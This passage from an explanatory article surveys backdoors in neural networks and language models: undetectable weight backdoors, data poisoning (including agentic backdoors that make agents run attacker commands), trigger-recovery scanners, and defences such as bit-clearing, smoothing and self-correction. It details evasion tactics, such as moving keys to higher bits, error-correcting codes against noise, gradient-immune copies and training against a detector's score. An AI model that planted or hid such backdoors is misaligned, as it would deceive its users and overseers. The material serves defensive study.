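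They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and none showed a significant difference from a clean model. The results were similar at ten settings that varied the network's size and the key's share of the inputs. To check that the tests had enough power to detect a difference, the researchers also compared two clean models, and again found no significant difference. This comparison shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but showing that they can catch a backdoor would take a comparison with a model known to be detectably different. The tests also don't search for the hidden direction, as an inspector who knew the construction would.

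The researchers' largest network had 128 inputs, and the longest key involved 40 of them. They chose these sizes for convenience and don't present them as cryptographically secure. They implemented the attack and left the proof of hardness to the theoretical papers. They didn't test inspectors who adapt their queries to earlier answers, or whether the backdoor survives further training. They also point out a risk to the planter that the theorem doesn't cover. Every activation adds the same vector to the input, so a defender who logs inputs might notice the same offset recurring in unrelated submissions.

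### From random weights to trained networks

Banks and hospitals rarely use networks with a random, untrained layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a second white-box construction, for random networks with a different type of unit, and later researchers have tried to extend its idea to trained networks. It relies on a problem called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. An inspector receives t lists of d numbers and has to decide between

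N(0, I) and N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The task is to tell apart two sets of lists, each list containing d numbers. In the first set, every number is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. In the second, the lists vary slightly more along a secret direction v, which involves only a few of the d coordinates, and θ is the strength of the extra variation. The direction is easy to find when θ is large, but no known efficient algorithm finds it when θ is small enough. This difficulty follows from the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one in which someone has secretly connected all members of a small group to one another. In the backdoored model, the lists are the weights of the hidden units, and the key pushes an input along v.

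*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* shows how to hide a backdoor in the weights of a trained image classifier. These weights have no known distribution in which to hide it, so the researchers create such a distribution by adding random noise to some of the weights in the last layers. The network with only this noise serves as the clean reference. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a faint signal along secret sparse directions, so telling the two apart amounts to solving sparse PCA.

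The guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic one. An efficient inspector's advantage must shrink towards zero as the layers grow, but it need not become negligible. The researchers note that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound.

The experiments covered three types of network on three sets of pictures. For each combination, the table gives the share of triggered pictures that the backdoored model assigned to the planter's chosen class, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures compared with the clean model's. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

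| Pictures | Network | Triggered pictures misclassified as planned | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ConvNet | 99.5% | 80.2% → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 86.8% → 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | 97.5% → 97.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 75.5% | 91.1% → 85.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 94.3% → 85.2% |
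| SVHN (house numbers) | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 96.9% → 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 75.0% | 88.7% → 80.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 94.4% → 87.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 98.0% → 97.6% |

The attack works reliably on CIFAR-10 but not on traffic signs, where its success rate varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. The trigger may change each pixel by up to 24/255, three times the change that is enough to fool an ordinary undefended image network.

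The researchers ran three published detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean ones for each combination. All three detectors try to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model. Their mean advantage, measured as the absolute difference between detection and false-alarm rates, was 0.12, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. It may be no better than guessing, because in small samples this measure averages above zero even for a detector that guesses. With ten models on each side, a detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would score about 0.16 on average.

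For most combinations, one of the three detectors flagged either every model or none, so it was hardly informative. Another reached an advantage of 0.5 for two combinations and 0.1 or less for five.

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it does better on some of these models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy clean model was 86.8% accurate and varied by 0.6 points between runs, while the backdoored one was 78.3% accurate and varied by 4.3. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, an inspector who flagged every model below 85% would have an advantage of roughly 0.9. The inspector in the paper's formal game has everything this test needs, including labelled pictures.

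This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers what happens as layers grow without limit, but at its actual size, this network has a detectable backdoor in the game's sense. The Vision Transformer is much stronger evidence for the attack, because its accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points on any set of pictures. To notice a drop in accuracy, an actual buyer would also need to know how accurate an honest model should be, and a supplier can advertise the lower figure.

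Retraining the last layers on a few hundred clean pictures cut the attack's success on the SVHN version of ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 3.1%, but two of the three CIFAR-10 models still misclassified over 99% of triggered pictures.

### What counts as a clean model

Eggen and colleagues object that the clean reference model in this proof is artificial. Ordinary training procedures don't add calibrated noise to the finished weights, so the proof compares the backdoored model with one that honest suppliers don't produce. They also note that the method relies on ReLU, a type of unit that many modern networks have replaced.

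*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* replies to the first point by arguing that a network's behaviour determines whether it is backdoored, and that the noise hardly changes the original network's behaviour. In the experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of pictures. Any sound detector must therefore classify the noisy model as clean, and if it can't tell this model from the backdoored one, it must classify the backdoored one as clean too.

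The reply works against a detector that must judge every possible model correctly, but a buyer doesn't need to do that. If honest suppliers don't add noise, a buyer who could recognise it could reject every noisy model without rejecting any honest supplier's, just as the bank could refuse obfuscated models. The theorem doesn't cover whether anyone can recognise the noise in trained weights.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by giving up the proof. They observe that any network that can tell two classes apart must contain an internal direction that separates them. Their attack strengthens the network's response along such a direction, then computes a small change to the picture that pushes the response that way. On this view, a planter only needs to amplify a structure that training has already created, instead of adding a foreign one.

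The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on pictures of everyday objects and three kinds of medical image, with 16 pairings of an original class and a target class. The models classified between 85% and 100% of triggered pictures as the target class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed in most of the Vision Transformers but fell by as much as nine percentage points in ResNet-18. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, found none of the backdoors.

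The backdoor's own contribution varies a great deal. In nine of the 16 pairings, the triggered pictures fooled the clean networks more than half the time. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger worked on 96% of pictures in the clean Vision Transformer and 100% in the backdoored one, so the backdoor added almost nothing. For one pair of blood-cell types, the figures were 0% and 89%.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that inspection can't find this backdoor, but concede that they have no proof. They argue that trained weights already contain many irregularities that resemble the planted one, so any test would produce many false alarms. They also concede that the secret direction isn't random, so an inspector who knows the method could estimate it. Their conjecture assumes that the buyer cannot train clean models for comparison, though a large company or a government laboratory often could.

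### Undetectable relative to what

In each result, "undetectable" is relative to a set of honest models, an assumption about which problems are hard, and a class of networks. These differ enough between results that a guarantee for one construction is little evidence about another.

| Result | Honest models in the comparison | What undetectability assumes | Networks covered | Inspector's advantage |
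|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | first layer drawn from the bell curve | lattice problems are hard | one hidden layer, random and untrained | negligible |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | networks that honest suppliers have obfuscated | obfuscation and one-way functions exist | any network, once obfuscated | negligible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | first layer drawn from the bell curve | nothing | frozen, compressing first layer and no narrowing later | at most about √(m/n) |
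| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | a trained network plus random noise | sparse PCA is hard | image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | shrinks as layers grow |
| Eggen and colleagues | ordinary trained networks | the claim is itself a conjecture | tested on two types of image network | no proven limit |

The bank will most likely buy a network that the supplier trained end to end and delivered in readable form, with no frozen random layer and no added noise. None of the four proofs covers such a network. The bank can therefore benefit from insisting on one, because the planter then has no proof that the backdoor will escape inspection. However, no known inspection method is certain to find a backdoor in such a network.

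## Backdoors learned from poisoned training data

An attacker can put a backdoor in an ordinary trained network by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a bad output. The network learns the backdoor during training, so the attacker doesn't have to write a check for the trigger or choose any weights. This is called data poisoning, and most backdoors that researchers study in practice come from it.

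Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the idea on a classifier of handwritten digits and then on one for US street signs. Like the bank, they worried that a network trained by an outside company could come back tampered with. In the loan story, Snoogle could add a few thousand invented applications whose amounts end in 37 cents, all marked "approved". Training would then produce weights that approve such applications.

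Snoogle doesn't control which setting that is, whereas someone who plants a keyed check decides exactly what it accepts. The attacker also doesn't have to be the supplier. Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison a model.

### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share, so larger models seemed harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data in which gibberish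 follows a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

An attacker could feasibly get 250 documents into a training corpus by automating comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus, so the attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages.

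Gibberish is easy to learn, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, trained models on it, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue the attacker's command when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name. In 32 attempts per triggered prompt, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1%.

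A rare string worked less well as a trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the same poisoning rate, but on only 1.4% when the researchers used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that reliably taught models to produce gibberish. General ability did not indicate whether a model had been poisoned, since poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and clean ones averaged 58.3%.

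In fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, however little clean data accompanied them, and success became common from about 1,000. Simpler attacks need fewer. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack from researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that is triggered by the length of the input and needed as few as 90 poisoned examples.

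### Learned triggers are blurry

An input with 127 of the 128 key bits correct does not activate the low-bit backdoor, but learned backdoors are rarely so exact. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat a fixed hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger.

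Phrases related in meaning to the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model with various phrases for Joe Biden and found that unplanted phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the bad behaviour.

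Backdoors do not always respond to near misses of the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the models mostly ignored triggers that merely looked similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor ignore near misses. When a backdoor does respond to them, a defender can expose it without finding the exact trigger.

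### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko proves that an attacker who teaches a model a rule using only examples can't keep that rule as secret as a cryptographic key from a defender who also has examples.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The planter draws inputs from some distribution D, labels each one with V, and runs a training procedure Train on the labelled sample S. The planter may design D with V in mind, for example so that half the inputs carry the trigger. Apart from that choice, only the labels may depend on V. Everyone knows the training procedure, and the starting weights and random numbers have nothing to do with V. Write B(M, x) = 1 if model M gives the planted output on x. Then define

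h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This takes labelled examples of V and returns a function that predicts V on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for V. Its error follows from how well the backdoor works. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and wrongly gives the planted output on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 13% of them and fires on 5% of the other inputs, then h is wrong on at most 9% of all inputs.

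A defender with as many labelled examples from D as the planter used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule without opening the model. Any efficient poisoning procedure that installs V is itself an efficient algorithm for learning V, so the planter cannot efficiently install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Someone with a copy of the rule can tell which inputs are triggers but can't always make one, just as a verification key lets its holder check signatures but not make them. Kaneko wants to use the copy to block triggers, because blocking them one at a time fails against an attacker who can keep making new ones.

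### Where the key can sit

The attacker might instead give the model a rule that depends on a secret key, such as a message authentication code. If the model evaluates the rule without calling an outside service, the key must be in the weights or the input, which includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the chat template. A defender who has everything needed to run the model can read the key in any of these places.

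If the key is in the weights, a poisoner can only have put it there through the labels, and the argument above applies again. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who plants the backdoor by another route, such as writing the weights directly, tampering with the random numbers used in training, optimising the training inputs against the key, or having a remote server do the checking. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route of this kind. The result helps the bank against an outsider who poisons its data, but Snoogle, which trains the model, can use the other routes.

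### The attacker and the defender compared

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made by Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023, and the trigger rules all had the form

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise

The multipliers w₁ to w₁₆ are the secret. In the learnable version, one multiplier is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. A learner can find that position by checking each of the 16 in turn. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers are random numbers from 0 to 1023. Recovering them from labelled examples is an instance of learning with rounding, which is closely related to the lattice problems behind the white-box undetectable backdoors.

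The attacker fine-tuned each model to produce a fixed sentence on triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same original model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.5. The table also covers three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern spread over many words (BITE). All results are for 10,000 poisoned triggers.

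| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret multipliers (range over four models) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Hidden Killer (average) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd (average) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE (average) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In the hard version, the attacker's models learned their training examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on them, but did not generalize to new ones. The Llama model produced the planted sentence on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers, so the secret made no difference to its behaviour.

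The hard version is weaker evidence about cryptography than its name suggests, because sixteen multipliers are far too few for a secure lattice problem, as Kaneko acknowledges. The difficulty at this size comes from how neural networks learn. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can neither install nor recover such a rule. It doesn't test a defender who uses specialised lattice algorithms, but a defender hardly needs them when the attack has already failed.

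### Where the examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and the experiments supplied thousands of them. With 10 triggers, both sides did no better than chance, even on the learnable rule. With 1,000, the defender's accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.79. A bank that knows of 1,000 activated applications has already found its backdoor and only has to work out the rule. Otherwise, it would have to find triggers among ordinary applications, where one in a billion might be a trigger. Kaneko accepts that access to the weights doesn't by itself produce representative examples, and suggests that they can come from red teaming or from investigations after an incident.

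Trigger inversion is the main way to recover triggers from the model itself. The defender picks a suspicious output and searches for a short addition that makes the model produce that output on many different inputs. Text can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and the number of candidates is enormous. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 150,000 to the power k for a trigger of k tokens, which is more than 3 quadrillion for three tokens.

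Kaneko measured how many examples a defender needs to learn a trigger rule that fires only when all of k chosen strings appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, a 2022 inversion method, to propose likely triggers, and labelled them with the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, these examples were as useful as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. When given true labels, the defender did about as well as the attacker at every k, so the added difficulty came from getting the examples.

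### How well current methods recover triggers

Inversion also produces false triggers, because some words push a model towards an answer through their ordinary meaning. Li and colleagues poisoned a small model that rates film reviews so that it rated negative reviews as positive when "Tell me seriously." was added. When they ranked single tokens by the strength of this effect, "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. They then penalised tokens that moved the model's internal state towards its state for genuinely positive reviews, and "seriously" rose to second place.

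*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied the same penalty to backdoors that make answers longer. This recovered the three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while a simpler method recovered it in 7 to 19. These are good results for short, fixed phrases when the defender knows which outputs to suspect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that finds triggers without knowing the bad output. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out those examples, trigger included. The scanner collects 510 outputs, looks for recurring strings, and tests which of them affect the model as a trigger would, for instance by making its output much more predictable. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor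 and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the planted one.

Hughes and colleagues ran a wider test and got worse results. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and assumed a defender who knows what behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave with or without a backdoor.

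Trying about 24,000 tokens one after another did better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. A defender could try the whole vocabulary to find a single-token trigger, but there are too many longer phrases to try them all. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, which made the ranking meaningless.

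A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Clean fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each score with those from a few cleanly fine-tuned copies. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

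Khilar then broke the method by adding the method's own score to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, and the method recovered none of the eight triggers. This attack requires control of the training procedure, so Snoogle could use it, but someone who can only slip documents into a corpus could not.

All these methods look for words, but a learned rule need not depend on any particular word. MetaBackdoor's rule is a threshold on length, so a long conversation can cross it without anyone typing anything unusual. A defender with a few dozen examples, labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, could probably work out the rule by sorting them by length. But a search that only adds short phrases may never find even one input that activates it.

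## Defences that work without finding the backdoor

A defender who can't find a trigger can still treat every model as if it had a backdoor and disrupt whatever the trigger would depend on. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Soap removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also argues that researchers should invest in remedies that don't require detection.

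### Clearing the low bits

The low-bit backdoor depends on the exact values of 128 pixel bits, so a defender can erase those bits. Before an image reaches the model, the defender's software sets the lowest b bits of every pixel to 0. This darkens an 8-bit pixel by at most 2^b − 1 levels (1 level for b = 1, 7 levels for b = 3). With b = 1, pixel values of 150 and 151 both become 150.

All 128 key bits then read 0, so the check passes only if the planter happened to draw an all-zero key, which has probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The guarantee extends well beyond this one check. Write R(x) for the cleared version of an image x. If Activate changes only bits that the defender clears, then R(x′) = R(x), and therefore

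h̃(R(x′)) = h̃(R(x))

If a trigger changes only an input's low-order bits, clearing those bits gives the model the same numbers with or without the trigger, so it can't treat the two inputs differently, whatever its code or weights. Clearing also defeats backdoors that use a scrambled key or a signature, provided the planter puts the key or signature in the cleared bits. It works against the obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues too, which no efficient inspection can detect, because that backdoor reads its seed and signature from low-order bits.

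Clearing low bits removes detail from the image. Clearing one bit probably barely affects accuracy on photographs, since writing hundreds of low bits in the wrong pixels left the accuracy of Ngo and colleagues' classifier almost unchanged. For larger b, the defender can measure the lost accuracy by running cleared test images through the model. At b = 7, only two brightness levels remain, so a handwritten digit would still be readable, but most photographs would lose much of their content. The bank's remedy would do even less harm, since it could round the income and the requested amount to the nearest hundred before running the classifier, and then lend the exact sum.

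A planter who expects clearing can move the key to a higher bit. If the defender clears three bits, the key can go in the fourth, which is worth 8 levels. Activate can change that bit by pushing the pixel across a multiple of 8. For example, raising a pixel from 151 to 152 changes the fourth bit, and the change survives because clearing turns 151 into 144 but leaves 152 as it is. Away from pure black and white, the change is never more than 4 levels and averages 2.5. Clearing three bits darkens pixels by 3.5 levels on average, so the defender distorts every image more than the planter distorts an activated one. Each further cleared bit roughly doubles both distortions.

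The checksum backdoor survives the clearing of low-order digits for a different reason. Its check uses only the signs of the coordinates, and Activate flips signs without changing magnitudes. Clearing the low-order digits of −0.9, for example, leaves it negative. In the digit images, after the planter subtracts the midpoint of 127.5, a pixel's sign is determined by its highest bit, so the sign is preserved unless the defender clears all eight bits.

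Rounding interferes with the smallest checksum edits. Activate can keep its changes tiny by flipping the sign of the coordinate nearest zero in each group, but rounding towards zero turns a small negative value into 0, which counts as positive. In the example with a million coordinates and 128 groups, rounding in steps of 1/128 would change the sign of about 30 coordinates per group. Each group's parity would then be nearly random, and the backdoor would stop working. A planter who expected this would have Activate compute the parities after rounding and flip only coordinates larger than 1/128 in magnitude, so each flip would change a coordinate by more than 2/128.

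For text, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest running prompts through a second language model that corrects typos, which would erase a message hidden in misspellings. The buyer has to pay for and trust the second model, and the correction does harm when a misspelling matters, as when a user asks for help with proofreading. In an example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, tax evaders learn to write "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street" so that a fraud detector passes their filings. Similarly, a tax agency could convert every address to a standard form before running the detector. Neither remedy would erase a message hidden in the choice between synonyms such as "big" and "large".

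Kalavasis and colleagues also suggest adding noise to numerical inputs, which disturbs the same bits that clearing would erase. They caution that an attacker can modify the backdoor to get past any particular fix, as has happened repeatedly in cryptography. They don't construct the modified attacks, which they consider outside the scope of a theoretical paper. The buyer does have one advantage, because they can choose how to clean the inputs after the attacker has settled on the check and delivered the model.

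### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing is a more general way to make small edits useless. Instead of running the model on the input x, the defender runs it on many copies of x with different random noise and averages the scores:

g(x) = average of h̃(x + t) over random noise t

This defence averages the model's output over many copies of the input, each with random noise t added. Each coordinate of t comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed the defence in 2022 for models that output a score between −1 and 1. They note that the number of copies needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the input. By the bound they use, about 1,060 copies put the average within 0.1 of its true value with 99% confidence, so each decision still takes over a thousand runs of the model.

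For any two inputs x and x′, they prove that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance and e√2 is about 3.84. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two clouds of points. If σ is much larger than the distance between the clouds' centres, the clouds almost coincide, and so do the average scores. This is true of any model, including one that a malicious supplier designed.

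The noise must therefore be much larger than the perturbation that activates the backdoor. By the formula, σ must be about 15 times the perturbation's length to keep the score from moving by more than 0.25. Directly calculating how much the noise clouds overlap gives a constant of about 0.8 instead of 3.84, so about 3 times the length is enough.

In the digit classifier, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, activation moves an image by at most √132/255, or about 0.045. Even with the better constant, smoothing would need a σ of about 0.14, or 37 brightness levels of noise on every pixel, to protect against every possible check that responds to an edit of that size. Much less noise defeats this particular check. At σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, the lowest bit of a mid-grey pixel is already close to random.

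Noise also makes the model less accurate. Suppose the model approximates a true function f\*, and its error is the average absolute difference from f\*. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region and f\* changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the error, where d is the number of coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which L is 1/d^(3/4), the model's error is ε and σ is εd^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and any two inputs closer than about εd^(1/4)/15 get scores within 0.25 of each other.

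The example illustrates growth in d but gives little protection at realistic sizes. With a million coordinates and an error of 0.05, the protected distance is about 0.1, but changing a single yes-or-no answer from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1. In practice, a buyer doesn't need the assumptions about f\*, because the limit on how fast the score can change holds without them and the buyer can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on test data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggesting that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing.

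A planter who knows the noise level σ can design a backdoor that uses larger edits, or can encode the key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition to recover the key after some of it has changed. Suppose the noise flips each key bit with probability 5%. All 128 bits survive only about once in 700 attempts, so a check that requires every bit to be correct almost always fails. If the planter stores each bit in five pixels and the check takes a majority vote, all 128 bits come through about 86% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their signature backdoor can use such codes to survive noise much smaller than the perturbation that activates it.

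The code makes the edit five times as wide, using 640 of the 784 pixels for the key alone. The code also fails if the defender randomises every low bit, because no information remains to recover. The planter then has to use higher bits, and the defender has to add more noise. Eventually the noise ruins the model or the edits become visible.

A more basic objection, from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, is that smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near the input. In their tax example, a malicious supplier could build a secret whitelist into the fraud detector so that it always passes filings by certain people. To defeat smoothing, the supplier only has to make the model give the wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood of each favoured filing. All the noisy copies then land inside that neighbourhood, so the averaged answer is wrong too. The neighbourhoods contain so few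 other filings that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the smoothed score still changes gradually from one filing to the next. Smoothing protects against an applicant who gets a different answer by editing a few digits, but not against a model that is wrong about a particular person whatever the digits are.

### Training the model further

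There is little reason to expect that a buyer can disrupt a backdoor that relies on a keyed check by fine-tuning the delivered model on clean data. Ordinary data never makes the check pass, so its output stays at 0. Small changes to the check's weights typically leave the output at 0, so gradient descent typically does not change them.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a planter can make a whole network immune to gradient descent. The planter puts three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

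v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes their majority vote. It computes the same function as the old network, with one extra layer and about three times the size. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one vote, so the other two copies still determine the output. Small changes to the final unit's weights or threshold make no difference either, because the sum of the votes is always 0 or 3. Every gradient is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent never moves any weight, whatever the buyer trains the network to do.

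A buyer who trains the network on new data and sees no weight change at all has good reason to suspect a backdoor, because an ordinary network's weights would change at least slightly. The buyer can also train a fresh network on the delivered model's answers to ordinary inputs. None of those inputs pass the backdoor's keyed check, so the copy won't learn the check. This method needs no new labels, but it requires a full training run, and the copy may be less accurate.

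Fine-tuning has had mixed results against backdoors in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could survive it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* concludes from its retraining experiments that fine-tuning is unreliable as the only defence.

Eggen and colleagues report that none of three further treatments removed the backdoor from their image classifiers without making the model unusable. The first, fine-pruning, deletes units that stay inactive on clean data, which might contain the backdoor, and then retrains the rest. The second limits the size of the weights, and the third adds random noise to them. Fine-pruning probably failed because the attack strengthens a direction the network already uses, so the units involved are active on clean pictures and are not deleted.

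Their test was also hard for any treatment to pass, because many of the triggers fooled the clean networks too. In those cases, even restoring the exact clean weights would have left the trigger working.

### Removing a backdoor with random queries

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues wanted a provable remedy, so they adapted program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 17 and 25 without relying on the program's direct answer, a user can pick a random number, say 60, and ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. Asking for 77 + 65 then gives 42, because the two 60s cancel.

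Each of the three questions is effectively random, so the program gets each one wrong about 15% of the time. The result is therefore wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to learn which inputs the program gets wrong.

To use this against a backdoor, the buyer replaces a suspicious input with random ones on which the model is known to be accurate. The planter can corrupt the model's answers on any particular input and everything near it, but corrupting its answers on a large share of all inputs would make the model fail the buyer's accuracy test.

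The simplest case is a task in which the true answer is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. To estimate the answer for an input x\*, the buyer draws a random input x, then picks a second input x′ on the straight line through x\* and x. A linear function has a straight graph along that line, so the buyer can estimate the answer at x\* from the model's answers at x and x′. The buyer repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the estimates, which a minority of corrupted answers can't shift far.

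The buyer must choose x′ so that, taken on its own, it is also a uniformly random input. A random spot on the line wouldn't meet this requirement. In a 100-dimensional ball with x\* at the centre, half of such spots would lie in the inner half of the radius, but a uniformly random point of the ball lies there with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The planter could therefore corrupt that whole inner region without noticeably affecting the model's accuracy, so this method would have the same weakness as smoothing.

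Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that, if the supplier's model is accurate, the buyer's answer is within a tolerance δ of a fixed function, except with negligible probability. This function depends only on the task, not on which model the supplier sent. The guarantee covers every input x\*, including those the planter chooses. The buyer needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows with n.

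This defence severely reduces precision. In many dimensions, random points crowd near the edge of the region, so x and x′ are close to each other and far from x\*. Small errors in the model's answers at x and x′ therefore grow in the estimate at x\*. To get answers within δ, the buyer needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly every input, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, predictions within 1,000 dollars require a model accurate to within 50 cents.

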